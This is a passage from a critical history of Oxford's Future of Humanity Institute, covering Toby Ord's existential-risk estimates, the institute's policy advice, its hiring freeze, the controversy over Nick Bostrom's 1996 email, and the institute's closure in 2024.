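| **All human-made risks** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

Ord gives these as his own rough judgements and warns that the true figures could easily be three times higher or lower. For natural risks, he used geological and astronomical records, along with the limit that humanity's long survival sets on the rate of natural extinction. For AI, he started from the view, common among researchers, that there was about an even chance of machines outperforming people at almost every task within a century. He then allowed for a substantial chance that people would lose control of such machines. He also assumed that humanity would respond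 to the dangers, and his estimates would have been higher otherwise.

If the human-made risks in the table are independent, they combine to about 18 per cent, close to Ord's one in six. AI, engineered pandemics, and the two categories of other and unforeseen risks account for nearly all of this, and the rest add up to only about 0.3 per cent. Changing the AI estimate alone from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 would reduce the total to about 1 in 10. Ord's figure therefore depends mostly on the estimates with the least evidence from past events.

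Cremer and Kemp's objection to putting numbers on such guesses applies to this table. The philosopher David Thorstad, who used to work at the neighbouring Global Priorities Institute, has argued that researchers in this field exaggerate the risks and that little published evidence supports the figure for engineered pandemics. People who worry about information hazards have a reason not to describe the most dangerous scenarios, but readers then cannot check the estimate.

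In 2022 FHI published a report by Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock on improving judgements of existential risk. Karger and Tetlock also helped to run a tournament that year in which 80 specialists and 89 forecasters with excellent records debated these risks for months.

| By 2100 | Median specialist | Median forecaster | Ord, for existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 17% |
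| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Extinction caused by engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 3% |

Ord's figures should be somewhat higher because they cover more than extinction, but that can hardly explain why his estimate for engineered pathogens is more than 300 times the forecasters'. Months of argument did little to narrow the disagreement between the two groups. The forecasters' record on shorter-term questions does not show that their estimates are better. They gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year.

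The estimates are still useful because they show what Ord thought and where he disagreed with others, which a phrase like "a serious risk" would have hidden. For example, he considered engineered pandemics about 300 times as dangerous as natural ones. In 2024 Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book and that the risk from nuclear war had risen.

Sandberg also calls *The Precipice* the first book-length treatment of existential risk for a wide audience, but several earlier books make that hard to accept. The philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World*, on the science and ethics of human extinction, in 1996. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote *Our Final Century* (2003) for general readers, and gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. Richard Posner, an American judge, followed with *Catastrophe* in 2004. Phil Torres even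 subtitled a 2017 book *An Introduction to Existential Risks*. Ord's book may well have reached more people than Torres's, and it covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential more fully than Leslie or Rees did.

### Advice to governments and the United Nations

FHI had advised officials for years before the pandemic. In 2014 Ord and Nick Beckstead wrote a chapter on existential risk from new technology for the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser. In 2017 FHI contributed to a report on diplomacy and existential risk that followed a workshop with Finland's foreign ministry. Its recommendations included international exercises for a severe engineered pandemic. Most countries were unprepared when Covid arrived three years later.

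FHI's accounts of this work sometimes overstate the importance of an audience. Sandberg writes that Bostrom was invited to address the 70th session of the UN General Assembly, while Ough describes a briefing to a UN committee. The event was an October 2015 meeting organised by Georgia's UN mission and a UN research institute on crime while the Assembly was in session. Diplomats at the meeting heard about the dangers of AI but had no proposal to vote on.

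Sandberg lists eight people from FHI who presented to the British Parliament, including Bostrom, Ord, Lewis and Nelson. A parliamentary committee can question ministers and make recommendations, which the government is free to reject. In 2019 a general election cut short the inquiry on biological threats that Nelson had contributed to, weeks before the outbreak in Wuhan. In January 2023 Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne warned another committee that advanced AI could kill everyone. Others were also giving this warning by then, and the committee's interim report that August included existential risk among 12 challenges for AI policy.

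FHI's most detailed advice was *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks. Ord, Lewis, Nelson, Millett and others wrote it with colleagues at Cambridge and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank that published it. The Paymaster General, a minister in the Cabinet Office, mentioned it favourably in a speech. The table compares some of its main proposals with what the government later did.

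| Proposal | What followed | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Screen all orders for synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences | The government published screening guidance in October 2024, but compliance was voluntary | Partly |
| Make one body responsible for all biological threats | The 2023 Biological Security Strategy gave one minister the lead but left the work spread across departments | Partly |
| Keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons | Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use them, without excluding AI from supporting systems | Partly |
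| Bring more technical experts on AI into government | Britain founded the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023 | Yes |
| Appoint a chief risk officer for the whole government | The 2022 resilience framework created a head of resilience, a narrower post | Partly |
| Set up an independent institute for extreme risks | No such institute appears to exist | No |

*Future Proof* probably helped by giving officials detailed proposals when they were looking for some, but there is no public evidence that any of these decisions would have gone differently without it. The decisions had other possible causes. A House of Lords committee also called for a chief risk officer in December 2021, and the pandemic had given ministers their own reasons to improve planning. The United States was introducing rules on DNA screening at about the same time as Britain. The AI institute followed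 the release of ChatGPT and public warnings from many leading researchers.

FHI's ideas may have reached government more effectively through people than through reports. Sandberg writes that several junior researchers worked in government on secondment, and Jade Leung had helped to write *Future Proof* before she joined the AI Security Institute. Senior staff there can make decisions that a witness or an author can only recommend.

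In September 2021 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that humanity was like a sixteen-year-old, and quoted Ord's remark that we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble. But the speech was about climate change, which Ord considered a hundred times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe. Johnson used the comparison to urge other countries to give up coal and petrol cars and to plant trees, all of which his government already supported.

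Ord had more opportunity to influence the UN's own plans. He contributed a six-page section on existential risk to its *Human Development Report 2020*, and advised the Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations. In September 2021 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, published *Our Common Agenda*, which discussed threats to humanity's survival and proposed a declaration on future generations. UN members adopted a non-binding declaration in September 2024. The proposal closely matches Ord's advice, but many governments and campaigners had asked for something similar.

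## The dispute with the philosophy faculty and the hiring freeze

In 2018, the year of FHI's record grant, Bostrom wrote a poem, reprinted in Sandberg's history, that called Oxford a "big creaky wheel", slowed by a thousand meetings, emails and rules. He added that so much inefficiency left hiding places where something odd could grow. This had worked when FHI had four people, but by 2018 it was growing towards 40, and every appointment, grant and foreign trip made work for the faculty's administrators.

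### Too large for the arrangement

The University of Oxford's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)* gives the clearest figures from the faculty's side. It was part of a national assessment that helps the government divide research money between universities, and the faculty finished it after September 2020, at about the time of the freeze. FHI was easily the faculty's largest research centre, with 34 staff compared with 21 at the Uehiro Centre and 12 at the Global Priorities Institute. The faculty had a core of 55 professors and associate professors, and more than 150 philosophers in all. FHI had brought in £8.2 million, or about 30 per cent, of the £27 million in outside research funding that the faculty won over the assessment period. These figures do not support Ough's claim that FHI attracted more funding than its host, although they may leave out grant money that FHI had yet to spend.

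According to the submission, the Faculty Board, which governed the faculty, decided where to make appointments and had to be sure that any new activity had enough resources. For research centres, the faculty found office space before it let staff numbers rise. The submission adds that administrative support was especially important at the time because the faculty's centres were growing so fast. Sandberg also writes that the faculty had limited capacity to process appointments, so the two sides at least agreed that administrators were in short supply.

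Bostrom wanted to hire quickly, work with companies and charities, and hold conferences without taking each plan through the university's procedures. He told Ough that the faculty had "a very different cultural mindset", and caricatured it as hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy, waiting 40 years for that person to retire, and then hiring a replacement. This is unfair to a faculty that had recently built up feminist philosophy as a major subject and opened two research centres. But a permanent teaching post does commit a faculty for decades, which is a good reason to fill it slowly. FHI's posts lasted two or three years, and a candidate could easily take another job while the faculty deliberated. A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that FHI lost a recruit this way.

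The faculty and FHI also judged research differently. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers had a low opinion of the institute. Most of FHI's staff were not philosophers, so few had colleagues in the faculty who knew their work and might have defended it.

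Ough suggests that people who accepted Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* would see inefficiency as a serious moral wrong. But the paper puts safety far ahead of speed. The staff's impatience makes more sense if they thought dangerous technology was coming soon and they had little time to prepare.

### Complaints from each side

The institute's best-known complaint is that it took 308 emails to get a small, already approved grant into its account within the faculty. One of the institute's administrators turned the number into a joke unit of work, "the Oxford". At five minutes per email, one Oxford is about 26 hours, or more than three working days. Sandberg does not give the date or size of the grant, so it is hard to tell whether this was typical or the worst case that anyone remembered.

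Sandberg's more serious complaint is that the insistence on conventional academic careers sometimes practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups, though he describes no individual cases. The faculty was proud of its record on diversity. It reported in its submission that women had received 48 per cent of its appointments to professor and associate professor over five years, and that every selection committee had to include at least one woman and one man. Both accounts could be true, since the faculty's figure covers permanent academic posts and Sandberg was writing about FHI's researchers.

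The university, for its part, reprimanded FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of its own Outlook system and for travelling without risk assessments. Ough was also told about a SIM card that FHI had bought for a guest's stay in England. Nobody cancelled it afterwards, and the faculty ended up paying the monthly charges.

These are small offences, but the rules exist for sensible reasons. An employer is responsible for its staff's safety abroad, and it cannot easily protect or retrieve work correspondence in private accounts. Each lapse also made work for an administrator who had not caused it. The faculty has never published a list of its grievances, so these examples come from Ough and may not be the ones that mattered most to the faculty.

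The friction predated FHI's growth in 2018. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator in the early 2010s, wrote that in his time the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg admits that FHI several times made serious mistakes in dealing with other parts of the university because its staff misjudged how people would take a message. He thinks they needed friendly people within the university who could explain each side to the other.

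### A new chair

Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened when Chris Timpson, a philosopher of physics, became chair of the faculty in 2018. Timpson declined to comment, and Ough does not connect him with any particular decision. Bostrom would not discuss individuals, but he remembers 2019 and 2020 as a time of new rules, limits and procedures, all meant "to throw sand into the gears". He told Ough he wished he had closed FHI himself in one of those years.

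The faculty's documents don't make clear who was chair when the freeze began. Timpson signed the chair's letter in the faculty's magazine, Oxford Philosophy (2022), and announced there that he would hand over to Ursula Coope that autumn. But the submission from 2020 or early 2021 already names Coope as chair. Perhaps she was standing in while Timpson was on leave.

### The freeze

Near the end of 2020, FHI was no longer free to hire staff, take on research scholars or raise new money. According to Ough, this came as a shock. Every former staff member he interviewed believed the freeze was one of several measures meant to stifle FHI's work. The faculty has not explained its motive.

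A former employee gave another account of the freeze online under the username jtm, and acknowledged that it relied on conversations with other researchers and a few emails from the university. The three accounts differ slightly.

| Account | When the freeze began | Who imposed it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | 2020 | The faculty | Hiring and fundraising |
| Ough | Late 2020 | The university | Hiring and fundraising, among other measures |
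| jtm | By early 2021 | The university | Hiring, at FHI only |

FHI closed applications for its third group of research scholars in September 2020. This fits reasonably well with jtm's recollection that the programme tried to recruit them in January 2021 but could not.

The disagreement about who imposed the freeze may only be about wording, since the faculty is part of the university, but it affects what FHI could do about the freeze. FHI could hope that someone higher up would overrule the Faculty Board, but it had nobody left to ask if the decision came from the top of the university. According to the faculty's submission, the Board is responsible for deciding where to make appointments. This supports Sandberg's version, but no minutes recording the decision appear to be public.

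The Global Priorities Institute belonged to the same faculty as FHI, used the same building and had some of the same funders, and jtm reports that it kept recruiting long after FHI had to stop. The faculty had also opened its Institute for Ethics in AI in September 2020, which had six staff by the time of the submission, with more appointments planned. This is evidence against a suggestion, made in a reply to jtm, that FHI's freeze was just the general pause in hiring that Oxford introduced when the pandemic arrived. Lack of money is also an unlikely reason, because outside funders paid for most of FHI's posts.

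The submission contains nothing about a freeze or a dispute. The faculty praised the Research Scholars Programme and wrote, in the present tense, that it took in eight to ten scholars a year. The faculty also looked forward to FHI working more closely with computer scientists, biologists and specialists in international relations. This is limited evidence, since the faculty was presenting itself at its best to win funding, but it at least shows that the faculty was still happy to claim credit for FHI's work.

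Ough writes that FHI occasionally negotiated exceptions to the freeze, but he does not list them. jtm arrived in October 2021 but was probably not an exception, because jtm remembers receiving the job offer in late 2020. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant for young researchers, which it planned to pay through the university, is more likely to have involved one. The faculty must also have kept renewing some contracts, since it announced only in late 2023 that it would stop renewing them.

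A ban on fundraising could harm FHI even when it had millions of pounds unspent, because the institute could not freely move earmarked money to researchers whose contracts were about to run out.

### How a freeze empties an institute

A hiring freeze can shrink an institute that relies on fixed-term contracts without anyone being dismissed. The Future of Humanity Institute's job description for a research scholar listed a 24-month term, after which the post ended unless someone acted to continue it.

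Suppose an institute has 40 people on two-year contracts, and half of the contracts end each year. Sandberg roughly estimates that 30 per cent of the people FHI hired were offered an extension. At that rate, 6 of the 20 people whose contracts end in the first year stay and 14 leave. In a normal year the institute hires 14 replacements and stays at 40. During a freeze it falls to 26. The next year the other 20 contracts end, another 14 people leave, and 12 remain.

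The table adds a third year and two other cases to this illustration, on the assumption that each extension lasts as long as the original contract. The numbers are invented, apart from Sandberg's 30 per cent.

| Terms during the freeze | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year contracts, 30 per cent extended | 40 | 26 | 12 | 8 |
| Three-year contracts, 30 per cent extended | 40 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
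| Two-year contracts, none extended | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

FHI probably shrank more slowly than the first row suggests, because several senior researchers stayed throughout and the faculty allowed some exceptions. But it lost its largest team at once when GovAI became independent in 2021. People also left before their contracts ended. A few months after joining, jtm went part-time to work for another organisation with a clearer strategy. jtm later resigned altogether, citing FHI's lack of management, support and strategy, and a wish not to be associated with it. The freeze stopped FHI from replacing the people who left, though it did not cause every departure.

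The hiring freeze affected junior researchers most, and Sandberg describes those who left as a promising and diverse group. When they left, FHI also lost the people from whom it would normally have chosen its next long-serving researchers.

The remaining researchers kept working, including on two projects that did not need large teams. Robert Long led a new programme on digital minds, studying whether AI systems could be sentient and what that would mean for ethics and policy. Sandberg expanded his work on "grand futures", in which he tried to calculate the physical limits of what an advanced civilisation could achieve.

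### The approach to the vice-chancellor

FHI then tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to tell the vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. Ough gives no exact date for the request but places it before August 2021. He does not define "autonomy", but judging by the staff's complaints, they probably wanted more control over appointments and spending.

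The foundation had given the faculty the largest donation in its history, mainly so that FHI could hire people. FHI was no longer free to do so, and the foundation could reasonably ask what had gone wrong.

The request was still risky because it went to the vice-chancellor, bypassing the faculty and the Humanities Division, whose officers FHI would have to keep working with. Universities also have good reason to be wary when a donor asks them to change how they govern a department, because a donor who can do that may also come to influence appointments and research. The freeze continued, and FHI's staff told Ough that the request had been poorly received. Nobody from the university or the foundation has described the conversation publicly, so we do not know what the foundation asked for or what answer it received.

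### The resignation letter

FHI suffered another setback in August 2021, when Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed and led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned. He addressed his letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies. Ough, who has read it, calls its tone gentle and conciliatory.

Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but wrote that he delegated badly and did not want to put much effort into communicating with staff. He also thought Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had harmed the institute. The letter that jtm quotes is almost certainly Cotton-Barratt's, since it came from a senior staff member who resigned that month. In it, the writer blamed FHI's inability to hire or raise money on an "unreasonably bad relationship with the faculty".

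Other evidence supports the complaint about communication. Tanya Singh held several senior administrative posts at FHI over five years and was at times Bostrom's executive assistant, yet she told Ough that she had knocked on Bostrom's door only seven or eight times. Being left alone suited Bostrom's research, but he also spent little time on relations with the faculty, which controlled FHI's appointments.

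The letter eventually reached the faculty, to the dismay of FHI's staff. Ough reports that Cotton-Barratt did not send it there, but does not say who did. It had gone to everyone at FHI and to people outside, so a leak was likely. The faculty now had written criticism of Bostrom's management from one of his most senior colleagues, while FHI was asking it to lift the freeze.

Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and attributed it to effective altruism's culture of extreme openness. He believes it "set us back administratively by about a year", though Ough does not report what the letter delayed. The freeze had already lasted most of a year with no sign of ending. Cotton-Barratt said in 2024 that he had written the letter hoping to help FHI become the best version of itself, and that Bostrom had done a great job of building the institute.

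### Trajan House

FHI moved from Littlegate House to Trajan House in 2021, during the pandemic, so many of the staff did not work there together until later. Bostrom called the new building "Corpsewatch Manor" because it overlooked a graveyard.

Sharing the building with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar charities made sense because they worked on many of the same problems, but the university's rules still applied to FHI's staff. They were not allowed to use the building's nap room, for example. The rooms were not much larger than the old ones, and unopened cardboard boxes stood in them for months. There was no longer a central room ringed with whiteboards, and senior researchers came in less often. As a result, FHI lost some of the casual conversation it had relied on for ideas.

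The move also took FHI further from the faculty while the faculty was planning to bring its people closer together. In its submission, the University of Oxford described a new humanities building, due to open in 2024, that would house some of the research centres and give the Institute for Ethics in AI a prominent place. However, the Global Priorities Institute was also in Trajan House and could still hire, so distance alone did not prevent a centre from hiring.

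A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that the university and the faculty had rarely shown much interest or pride in effective altruism, and suspected that personal grudges were to blame. The faculty's public attitude was friendlier. Ted Lechterman, a research fellow at the Institute for Ethics in AI, wrote in Oxford Philosophy in 2022 that the faculty had given the movement institutional support and a home for several of its leading thinkers and research groups. Timpson's letter in the same issue did not mention FHI, but it was short, dealt mostly with research funding and the year's events, and named none of the faculty's other research centres either.

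### The review and the departures of 2022

According to jtm, the faculty formally reviewed FHI in early 2022. Another participant in the online discussion wondered whether every department was being reviewed, but jtm was confident that only FHI was, partly because of an email the faculty had sent to the institute's staff. A commenter in *FHI has shut down yesterday*, an online discussion from the time of the closure, recalled being consulted in a review, probably the same one, of the institute's position within Oxford and the options for its future. The commenter said relations were "already highly dysfunctional" by then. The faculty does not seem to have published any findings, and jtm never heard the outcome.

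Even simple tasks were becoming difficult. At some point in 2022 FHI lost the ability to update its own website, which continued to describe it as a "world-leading" research centre. Sandberg does not explain how FHI lost this ability.

The shortage of administrators was worse. FHI needed people who could deal with the faculty's procedures, and the freeze made them hard to hire. The remaining administrators had more to do as a result, and Bostrom recalls that Singh worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks on end. He describes this effort as heroic, and it may well have been, but an institute that depends on such hours is likely to miss forms and deadlines, which would annoy the faculty again.

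Singh, who described what was happening to FHI as "death by a thousand paper cuts", left in June 2022. At that point the institute had the same number of staff as when she arrived in 2017, before the record grant and the Research Scholars Programme, though Ough does not give the number. The faculty replaced Singh with a part-time administrator on secondment, who covered only a fraction of her hours.

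Hopes rose briefly that summer, when people from Trajan House, including some of FHI's staff, travelled repeatedly to the Bahamas to discuss Sam Bankman-Fried's plans for large gifts to longtermist causes. Toby Ord was apparently among the few reluctant to get involved. The money would not have ended the freeze, but it might have paid for work outside the university. Bankman-Fried's business collapsed in the autumn, exposing an enormous fraud that damaged the reputations of effective altruism and FHI. By then the institute was holding fewer seminars and social gatherings, and Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had been there since 2019, felt that it was "dying a slow death".

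## The Bostrom email, the suspension and the closure

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried ran from the Bahamas, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Customers had begun to panic early that month, after a news report cast doubt on the finances of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Ough dates the collapse to October, before the panic began. When customers tried to withdraw their money, FTX could not pay because it had secretly passed billions of dollars of their deposits to Alameda. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. In March 2024, less than three weeks before FHI closed, a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

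Bankman-Fried had promised to give away all his wealth, once estimated at more than $22 billion. Fortune (2022) reported that billions of dollars meant for good causes were lost when his business collapsed. FHI does not seem to have received any of his money. The EA Forum's entry on the institute, which covers its funding up to July 2022, does not list him as a funder, and the fundraising freeze would have made a later gift difficult.

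FHI's known links to Bankman-Fried were personal. Nick Beckstead, who had assessed Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI, ran Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, which had planned to give at least $100 million in 2022 to projects for the long-term future. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former FHI intern according to Sandberg's history, also worked there. The fund's whole team resigned the day before the bankruptcy. FHI therefore lost a potential patron rather than existing income, but the fraud made effective altruism look reckless just before FHI's own scandal.

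### The email and the apology

In 1996 Bostrom was a 23-year-old student in London who sometimes posted on the Extropians mailing list. During a discussion of offensive communication, he wrote that he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" style, and that the more repugnant a logically correct statement sounded, the more it appealed to him. His example was a crudely worded claim that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it was true.

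Bostrom added that he did not dislike Black people or think it fair to treat them badly. He wrote that he was relying on what he had read about average IQ and might be wrong about the facts. He then used a racial slur to describe how most people would understand the sentence. According to Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, he warned the list that such provocation might be "less effective" with outsiders and could lead to "some personal damage".

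Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who had become a fierce critic of the movement, found the email in the list's archive. When Bostrom heard that someone was about to publish it, he published it himself, with an apology dated 9 January 2023. Sandberg shared the document on Twitter, which Bostrom did not use.

In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the message disgusting and the slur repulsive, and said he had first apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He also wrote that the email did not accurately represent his views "then or now". This is hard to reconcile with his 1996 statement that he thought the sentence was true, and he did not explain the difference. Perhaps he was disowning only the contempt the words expressed, not the claim about IQ.

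He was much less clear about that claim. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was deeply unfair and sometimes led to differences in cognitive ability. He then asked whether genes also contributed to differences between groups, but said he had no particular interest in the question and left it to people with more relevant knowledge. The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* pointed out that he had not explicitly apologised for the substance of his remarks about IQ.

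Bostrom's defenders in online discussions argued that he was being honest about the limits of his expertise, and that critics were reading things into the apology that he had not written. He did not say genes were responsible, but the part of the 1996 email that he published had made no claim about causes, so he had raised the genetic question himself. There is strong evidence that schooling, nutrition and disease affect test scores, while nobody has shown that genes explain gaps between racial groups. Bostrom could have said so without expertise in genetics. Readers who wanted him to take back the original claim found that he had also left open a genetic explanation.

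Black students at Oxford described how the email affected them. Joyce Ekakoro, who was studying philosophy, politics and economics, told Cherwell that it had "tainted" her time there. Deborah Ogunnoiki, who studied classics and philosophy, said it terrified her that someone who might have taught her would suggest that her race made her less intelligent. She felt the philosophers were protecting Bostrom more than their Black students.

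The faculty said in a statement on 13 January that it did not moderate its members' opinions but had no room for hate speech, and that its board rejected the views that had come to light and the email's "abhorrent language". The board's chair sent the statement to every philosophy student, with details of where to find support. The university condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible" and announced that it and the faculty were investigating, but had not yet decided what should happen to Bostrom.

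### Whether longtermism is a form of eugenics

Torres and other critics treated the email as evidence about longtermism as a whole. Torres called FHI's work a "noxious ideology" and "eugenics on steroids", according to Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. Eugenics is the attempt to improve the human population by influencing who has children or which traits those children inherit. Twentieth-century governments used it to justify forced sterilisation and mass murder.

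Vice reported that people had also criticised Bostrom's published concern about "dysgenic pressures" as eugenicist. He had used the phrase in his 2002 paper on existential risks to describe the possibility that less intellectually accomplished people would have more children, slowly making humanity less intelligent. In 2014 he and Carl Shulman published a paper on selecting embryos for intelligence during fertility treatment. They calculated that picking the best of ten embryos might raise a child's IQ by about 11.5 points if scientists could identify all the common genetic variants involved, which was far from possible at the time.

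Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity* is an unfriendly obituary from an American group that campaigns on the social effects of genetics. It made the connection in general terms, describing effective altruism, longtermism, genetic enhancement and transhumanism as interlocking and pernicious ideologies.

Bostrom anticipated the charge in his apology, writing that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but that some bioethicists also use the word for letting parents screen embryos, which is already legal in Britain and the United States. He broadly favoured giving parents wide choice, including over some enhancements. On this view, historical eugenics was evil because it was coercive and racist, and a parent's free choice is neither. Critics of enhancement answer that many private choices, shaped by money and social pressure, could still rank people by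 supposed genetic quality.

The passage on dysgenic pressures is weaker evidence than the phrase suggests. Bostrom noted that IQ scores had been rising for decades, and he thought natural selection was too slow to matter before new technology changed the situation. But he borrowed the vocabulary of the eugenics movement and treated the population's average intelligence as something the future might depend on.

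Whether the charge applies to longtermism in general depends on what future its supporters want to protect. Someone can try to prevent a pandemic from killing everyone without having an opinion on embryo selection. The criticism has more force against Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which emphasises technological maturity, because he hoped a mature civilisation would go beyond present human nature. Even so, one email written nine years before FHI opened cannot establish the motives of the dozens of people who later worked there.

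### The call for Bostrom to step down

Effective altruists also criticised Bostrom. The Centre for Effective Altruism, his neighbour in Trajan House, condemned his "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" in a short statement, *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom’s email*, and rejected what it called a callous discussion of ideas that had harmed Black people. The statement did not mention the apology.

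In March 2023 an anonymous writer on the movement's main online forum argued that Bostrom should give up the directorship but keep his professorship and continue his research. The writer claimed that Bostrom had worn out a series of administrators by interfering in their work and had discouraged efforts to improve relations with the university. He had also apparently published a statement on a very sensitive subject without asking anyone to check it. The writer argued that funders, partners and possible recruits would now be more reluctant to deal with him, and said that the last full-time researcher in the biosecurity group had just resigned, citing Bostrom's attitude to social justice. The writer predicted that the hiring freeze would continue if Bostrom stayed on as director.

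Some former staff agreed, one of them under his own name. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former administrator, had also been unhappy with the apology and took no position on whether Bostrom should go, but he credited Bostrom's vision and stubbornness with making FHI unlike anywhere else in academia. Another participant thought closing FHI in an orderly way would be better than letting a new director turn it into an ordinary training scheme for effective altruists. Others wondered who could replace Bostrom.

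They disagreed about whether FHI could do its distinctive work without Bostrom. Much of its best research was his, as Open Philanthropy had noted, but he could have continued that research without running the institute. The proposal to separate his research from the directorship was therefore reasonable, though a new director might not have persuaded the faculty to lift the freeze.

### The suspension and the finding

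The university suspended Bostrom during its investigation. Ough does not say when the suspension began, but it lasted at most about seven months. While suspended, Bostrom could not contact his colleagues or do anything connected with FHI. A former colleague told Ough that Bostrom was "an extreme stickler for rules", contrary to his reputation.

The suspension left FHI's staff without anyone who could speak for them. They wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but Ough was told that the university refused to talk to them because this was a matter for the director, whom they could not consult. A delay of a few months was damaging because the freeze was in force and many contracts were running out.

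Some research continued, and in August 2023 Patrick Butlin of FHI, Robert Long and 17 others published *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, which turned several scientific theories of consciousness into a list of features to look for in an AI system. According to one theory, for example, a system needs a central "workspace" that makes information available to all its specialised parts in order to be conscious. Butlin and his colleagues concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the features on their list. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which many philosophers dispute.

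The investigation ended that month in Bostrom's favour. By his account, the university told him on 10 August that it did not believe he was a racist or held racist views, and that it thought his apology was sincere. It also said it was encouraged that he had begun a process of reflection and "self-education". Bostrom added these passages to the web page with his apology and then returned to his duties.

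The university has not published its findings, and Bostrom quoted only part of the text. The passages he chose concern his character and sincerity. They do not show whether the investigators thought he had broken any rule, or what they thought of the question about genes.

### Four ways to save the institute

Senior staff looked for a way to save FHI throughout its last years. Ough reports four plans but explains the failure of only two.

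| Plan | What it might have solved | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a chief executive and keep Bostrom as research director | Complaints about his management | No reason reported |
| Move into one of Oxford's colleges | The faculty's control over appointments | No reason reported |
| Move to the physics department | The same, while staying within the university | Staff suspected that the philosophy faculty had sabotaged it |
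| Leave Oxford and become independent | The freeze and the university's rules | Staff did not want to lose their connection with Oxford |

Hiring a chief executive would have addressed much of the criticism from Cotton-Barratt and the anonymous writer. But FHI would have needed the faculty's permission to hire one, and the new manager would still have worked under the faculty's rules. A college could have offered more independence, but it would have had to settle dozens of awkward questions about contracts, offices and grants for an institute whose director was under investigation or had recently been.

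The two sides discussed the transfer to physics but got no further. Ough gives no evidence for the suspicion of sabotage, and the physicists may have had their own doubts about taking on a troubled institute with little connection to physics.

Leaving Oxford was the most practical plan, because GovAI had already left and gained the freedom to hire. FHI's senior staff valued the university's name and community more than that freedom, and their choice to stay led to the institute's closure.

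### The last months

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. Sandberg's history describes this as an announcement, but evidently some people did not hear it or did not understand that the whole institute would close. Lewis Hammond described the period as a "weird limbo". In March 2024 a university IT worker came to his desk in Trajan House and told him that FHI was closing and that he would have to give back his computer. Hammond told Ough that he was not even surprised to hear it this way.

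Bostrom was working on a book in an Alpine chalet. He told Ough that the news was a relief, because he had expected the faculty to let FHI "bleed out" slowly. *Deep Utopia*, his book about what would give life meaning if advanced AI solved humanity's practical problems, had come out that March.

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg handed in his laptop and joked in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024) that he had lost part of his "extended mind", referring to the philosophical idea that the tools people think with can count as part of their minds. He also wrote that telling thousands of contacts his new email address had produced something like an early obituary, only much nicer. University staff told the other organisations in Trajan House not to use FHI's empty room.

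Toby Ord arranged what staff called the institute's wake at a pub, the Holly Bush. In his eulogy he said that FHI's death had been "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. He also reminded them that FHI had lasted 19 years on what began as a three-year grant. Afterwards he replaced its website with the closing statement.

FHI staff had tried to predict what might end the institute, although some critics joked that researchers who studied the end of humanity had failed to foresee their own institute's closure. In 2019, staff listed possible existential risks to FHI in a shared online document, which remained private, and voted on them. Many suggested some form of trouble with administration, including a hiring freeze. Ten people also voted for the risk that too much of the institute's research would stay in private online documents.

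### The reasons given for the closure

The university issued two short public statements and gave no specific reason in either. The table compares them with Bostrom's account of what the university told him and with what FHI published.

| Source | Explanation | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| University's statement to Cherwell | It had taken a "difficult decision" | What made closure necessary |
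| University's statement to the Oxford Times | It regularly considers "the best structures" for research | What was wrong with FHI's structure |
| University, as reported by Bostrom | It lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI | Why it could not add capacity or move FHI elsewhere |
| Closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute | "Administrative headwinds", the freeze and the end of contracts | Why the faculty acted as it did |

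The university thanked the research team only in the first statement. In the second, it acknowledged the institute's contribution to an "emerging field" and said researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work. Ough later received the same statement. In both statements, the university either presented the closure as its own decision or did not say who made it, while FHI blamed the faculty in its own statement. These accounts are compatible if the faculty decided to let the contracts lapse and the university then approved the closure, but neither the faculty nor the university has described the process.

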